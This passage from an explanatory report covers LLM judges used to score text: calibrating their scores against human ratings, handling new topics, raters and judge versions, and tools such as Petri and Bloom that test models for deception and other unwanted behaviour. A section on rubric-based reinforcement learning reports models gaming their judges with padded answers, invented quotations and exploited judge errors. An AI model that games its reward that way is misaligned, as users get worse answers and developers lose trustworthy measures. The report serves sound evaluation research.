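An evaluator can let the judge decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. For example, people might check every summary that the judge gives a probability of error between 0.1 and 0.9. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites earlier research in which models replaced 9% to 33% of manual labelling in software engineering without significantly changing agreement among raters, provided that each model's confidence determined which cases it handled.

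This only works if the judge is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. In the experiment with medical errors, the prompt asked for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many judges gave high numbers to actions they judged safe. Checking with other judges may not help, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges often repeat another judge's confident errors.

People should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. If the judge is confident about 8,000 summaries and people find 10 wrong verdicts in a random 200 of them, about 400 of the 8,000 verdicts are probably wrong. The editor can then decide whether to accept that many mistakes or have people check more.

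The best use of people's time depends on how harmful each mistake would be. When repeated runs disagree on a case, MagicSchool puts it in a lower-priority list, because its analysts look for clear problems to fix and a separate system handles urgent ones. Rohlfs and colleagues say giving these cases lower priority would be inappropriate for a system that moderates conversations directly.

### Judges in alignment evaluations

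Alignment evaluations test whether an AI model behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as deceiving users. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It uses one model to simulate situations for the model under test and a judge to score the resulting transcripts.

Anthropic says the judges also pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to review. This review can expose false alarms, but finding bad behaviour that the judges missed would take a random sample of the other transcripts. *Interpreting Results*, from Meridian Labs' documentation for Petri, advises users to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores. That is sensible if the judge is equally strict with every model, but a bias towards one model's style would distort the differences.

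Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. Its judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed most closely with people on very low and very high scores.

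With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and an average of three or four transcripts per behaviour is too few to check each behaviour separately. Gupta and colleagues also refined the prompts by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, which they say probably helped those models rank highest. The correlation also doesn't test the cutoff, since a judge that scored every transcript one point too high would count every 6 as a 7 and raise the reported share.

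Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom by instructing models to show ten unusual traits and comparing each instructed model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two versions for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The test is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences between models, but not that a reported rate of, say, 20% is accurate.

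## When a calibrated judge stops matching people

A function that corrects a judge's scores is valid only while the texts, the raters, and the judge's model and prompt stay the same. If any of these changes, a raw score of 4 can correspond to a different human rating, but the function will still convert it the same way. Correcting an average with a fresh random sample avoids this problem because the sample comes from the current texts.

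### New topics and languages

A judge's scores on the same criterion can need different corrections on different topics. For example, on the USR criterion for engaging replies, the judges were much stricter relative to people on PersonaChat than on Topical-Chat. An offset correction fitted to PersonaChat would therefore make the Topical-Chat scores at least 0.42 levels too high on a three-level scale.

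*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measured how well corrections transfer between eight English-language tasks, including summarisation, mathematics and reading comprehension. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. A correction fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler correction fitted to only 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. These figures may not apply to ratings of writing quality, because the labels recorded whether answers were correct and nearly all the judges were small models.

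A change in the share of correct answers did little to predict that a correction would fail. Suppose a judge gives half of all answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%, and both figures are right. On a new task, 75% of the first half might be correct and only 25% of the second. The overall share would still be 50%, but every probability would be off by 50 points. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled answers from the new task aren't enough to guarantee that the probabilities can be corrected.

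Someone therefore has to rate texts on the new topic or in the new language. If the judge's scores still put those texts in roughly the right order, refitting the function is enough. If the scores don't separate good writing from bad in the new language, no function of them will help, and the evaluator needs a better judge or rubric.

### New writers and systems

The same score can also mean different things for human and model writers. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed sections from academic papers and had two language models write replacements. Judges using model-generated rubrics scored the replacements above the published sections every time. Without a rubric, judges comparing the two versions preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The paper assumes that the published sections are better, but no readers compared them in this test. If the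 assumption is right, a function fitted only to model-written sections would undervalue the human experts' work.

An evaluator can check whether the judge still matches people on a new writer's texts by having people rate some of them and comparing the judge's offset from those ratings with its offset for earlier writers. The new ratings can be used to correct the judge's average score. But if the rubric gives points for the wrong features, the judge will still rank the new writer's texts in the wrong order, and only a better rubric or judge can fix that.

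### Opposite errors in two groups

A correct overall average can hide opposite errors for two groups of writers, as in this invented example.

| Writers | Essays | Human mean | Corrected mean | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 800 | 3.6 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Learners of English | 200 | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

With a pass mark of 3, a typical learner passes by the human ratings but fails by the judge's corrected scores. Calibration within groups requires more than an offset of zero for each group, because errors on weak and strong essays can cancel within a group too. For every group and every corrected score s, it requires

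average human label of that group's essays with corrected score s = s

Checking this takes more labels. A random sample of 200 essays would include only about 40 by learners. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average difference for learners has a standard error of 0.13. Rating 100 essays from each group would reduce the standard error to 0.08.

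Combining groups can also hide changes over time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge checked 30% of the texts, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it.

A school could fit a separate function for each group, but then two essays with the same raw score would get different marks depending on the writer's group. It might prefer to reword a criterion that treats learners unfairly instead.

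### New raters

When new raters take over, the labels change while the judge's scores stay the same. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that lay users' criteria emphasised clarity, readability, format and tone over technical correctness. A function fitted to lay users' labels could therefore score a clear but inaccurate text higher than an expert would.

The simplest check is to have the new raters grade some texts that the old ones graded. If the new raters are just stricter, refitting the function to their labels is enough. If they weight the criteria differently, a single overall score may not be enough to predict their ratings. If the judge scored each criterion separately, the evaluator can fit new weights without running it again. If the new raters care about something that no criterion covers, the rubric needs another criterion.

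### A replaced judge model

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The table shows results for the main pool of proposals, with the shift measured in standard deviations.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Pairs tied under the new version | Share of the top 30% that changed |
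|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new judge can differ from the old one. If all the scores move up or down but the order stays the same, recalibration is enough. If the new judge weighs qualities differently and the order changes, no function can convert old scores into new ones, so the new judge has to score the old texts again. If the new judge gives nearly every text the same score, evaluators shouldn't use it in that setup.

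The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped separate flawed proposals from sound ones, but it went wrong when turning its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in the scores, and the model didn't have this problem when it graded code reviews.

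A change in how a judge ranks texts can also be an improvement. On a smaller test set, the new Gemma model separated sound proposals from flawed ones far better than the old version. Its average score shifted only slightly because it was stricter than the old version at some levels of quality and more lenient at others.

An evaluator can refit the function by running the new judge on the old human-rated texts, but adding the same amount to every score is often not enough. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch graded three AI research systems with the same rubrics and two judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash's average scores for the three systems were 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the difference between the top two was significant only in Claude's scores.

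Companies can also change a hosted judge without telling its users. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge's labels changed between scoring rounds although the researchers had changed nothing. Li proposes regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-rated texts. Because the texts and their human ratings stay the same, a lasting shift in the judge's offset on them must come from the judge. In tests with a real change of Gemini version, this method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product that the judge was evaluating. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

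### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they want from a text while they are grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine participants graded a model's attempts to extract names and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. The paper calls this criteria drift. A participant grading essays in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also added criteria, for opening hooks and grammatical errors, after reading essays in which these seemed to matter.

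When an editor's criteria drift, early and late labels mean different things. Suppose an editor rates 200 summaries and, halfway through, starts taking off a point if the cause of an event is missing. If half of the summaries omit the cause, the first 100 labels are 0.5 points too high on average by the new standard. A function fitted to all 200 labels will give scores about 0.25 points too high. If the summaries were in random order, the judge's offset from the editor's labels will seem to change halfway through. The editor can confirm that the criteria drifted by regrading some of the early summaries.

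To repair this, the editor has to update the rubric, regrade the early summaries, run the judge again and refit the function. Settling the criteria on a small pilot set first takes less work. *iRULER* (2026) found that applying a rubric to sample texts helped people find flaws in its logic and sharpen its descriptions. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the possibility that some revisions are reactions to the particular outputs people happened to see. The editor should therefore fit and test the judge on summaries that weren't in the pilot set.

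### Training a model to score well

Developers increasingly use judges' scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise criminal trials. The judge scores each summary with five yes-or-no checks on whether it gives the defendant, verdict, motive, sentence and date.

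| Stage | Typical summary | Checks passed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 words, correct, no sentence or date | 3 of 5 | 3.8 |
| Early in training | 80 words, correct, no date | 4 of 5 | 4.3 |
| Late in training | 400 words, all five facts, invented quotations | 5 of 5 | 2.1 |

At first the score and the human rating rise together. Later the model gains the last point by writing long summaries with invented quotations, which no check forbids. A straight line fitted to the first two stages would predict a human rating of 4.8 for the third. The model can also gain points from the judge's mistakes. If the judge passes any summary that says the court heard about the motive, training will favour summaries that mention a motive without saying what it was.

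Selecting texts by their scores usually affects a judge's calibration less than training a model to raise those scores. If scores and human ratings are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score but only 1.25 above the average human rating. A correctly fitted line for predicting human ratings from scores already allows for this difference. Training can change the relation between scores and ratings by producing texts unlike any that people rated.

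Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions and checked the training judge's verdicts with three stronger models. Early in training, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini, as the training judge, newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors included marking a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it.

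A better judge didn't solve the problem of gaps in the rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material usually raised the score. Models made all these judgments, but a general bias against the trained model's answers can't explain the reversal, because the same models preferred those answers when they used the rubrics.

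*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage in medicine to adding up the criterion scores. Training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Giving credit only when a whole group of related criteria was met raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9 without changing the wording of any criterion. Halving the maximum length of answers barely helped. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so these scores aren't a direct measure of clinical usefulness.

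The same training method improved creative and practical writing. Two judges, given no rubric, preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in nearly every pair. Whether rubric rewards reduce quality therefore depends on the task.

People evaluated the results in several experiments. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70.0% of annotations, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. In *Writer-R1* (2026), average scores from four experts rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for a smaller writing model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for a larger one. However, these four experts used the same criteria as the LLM judges, so they could have missed the same faults.

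Changing the rubric during training can extend the gains. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that with a fixed rubric for fiction, the training score kept rising but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. The paper's method adds a criterion every 100 training steps and has the judge compare pairs of stories. Human readers preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method changes both the rubric and the form of judging, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

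Li and colleagues repeatedly revised a rubric so that published paper sections scored higher than those the model wrote, then trained the model on the revised rubrics. In a blind comparison using the researchers' own papers, the trained model beat the original by 16 to 2. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the researchers were also the raters.

During training, developers can compare the training judge's scores with those of people or a separate, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in the training judge can't make its scores rise while the other scores fall. When the two sets of scores diverge, developers can collect new human labels to find out what has gone wrong. Refitting the scores may help for a while, but with further training the model can learn to exploit the refitted function too. A lasting fix requires adding a criterion for the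 missing quality, using a judge that makes fewer mistakes, or stopping training before quality falls.

### Qualities that nobody can list in advance

Some of what makes writing good may be hard to specify before reading it. In educational assessment, D. Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that preset criteria can't fully represent a marker's judgment and can distort grades. A marker using a rubric for structure, evidence and grammar might give full marks to a dull essay and mark down an original one that breaks the expected form. *Who Validates the Validators?* found that some participants had criteria they hadn't put into words, and noted that teachers often update their rubrics as they mark.

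Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, some standard of quality exists that the list can't predict at all. The proof doesn't show that real readers hold such a standard. They also report a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the order of quality, compared with 0.908 for judgments made by comparing texts in pairs. Part of that gap could come from seeing two texts together rather than from dropping the criteria.

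People can sometimes describe a quality that a rubric is missing once they have seen examples. The first rubrics in Li and colleagues' study listed the content each section should cover, and they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things out on purpose. After revisions based on published sections, the rubrics rewarded careful selection and economy instead. On five held-out papers, the average score of the published sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

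A rubric can also include a question about overall quality alongside its criteria, as LLM-Rubric does. People should answer that question too, because an average of their criterion scores would miss any quality the rubric misses. Suppose an editor gives a summary of a crime report a 2 overall, although it scores 5 for accuracy, coverage and clarity. The editor might notice on rereading that it mocks the victim, which would suggest adding a criterion for tone. Asking the judge for an overall score helps only if the judge can recognise what people value, which GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't do in the LLM-Rubric study.
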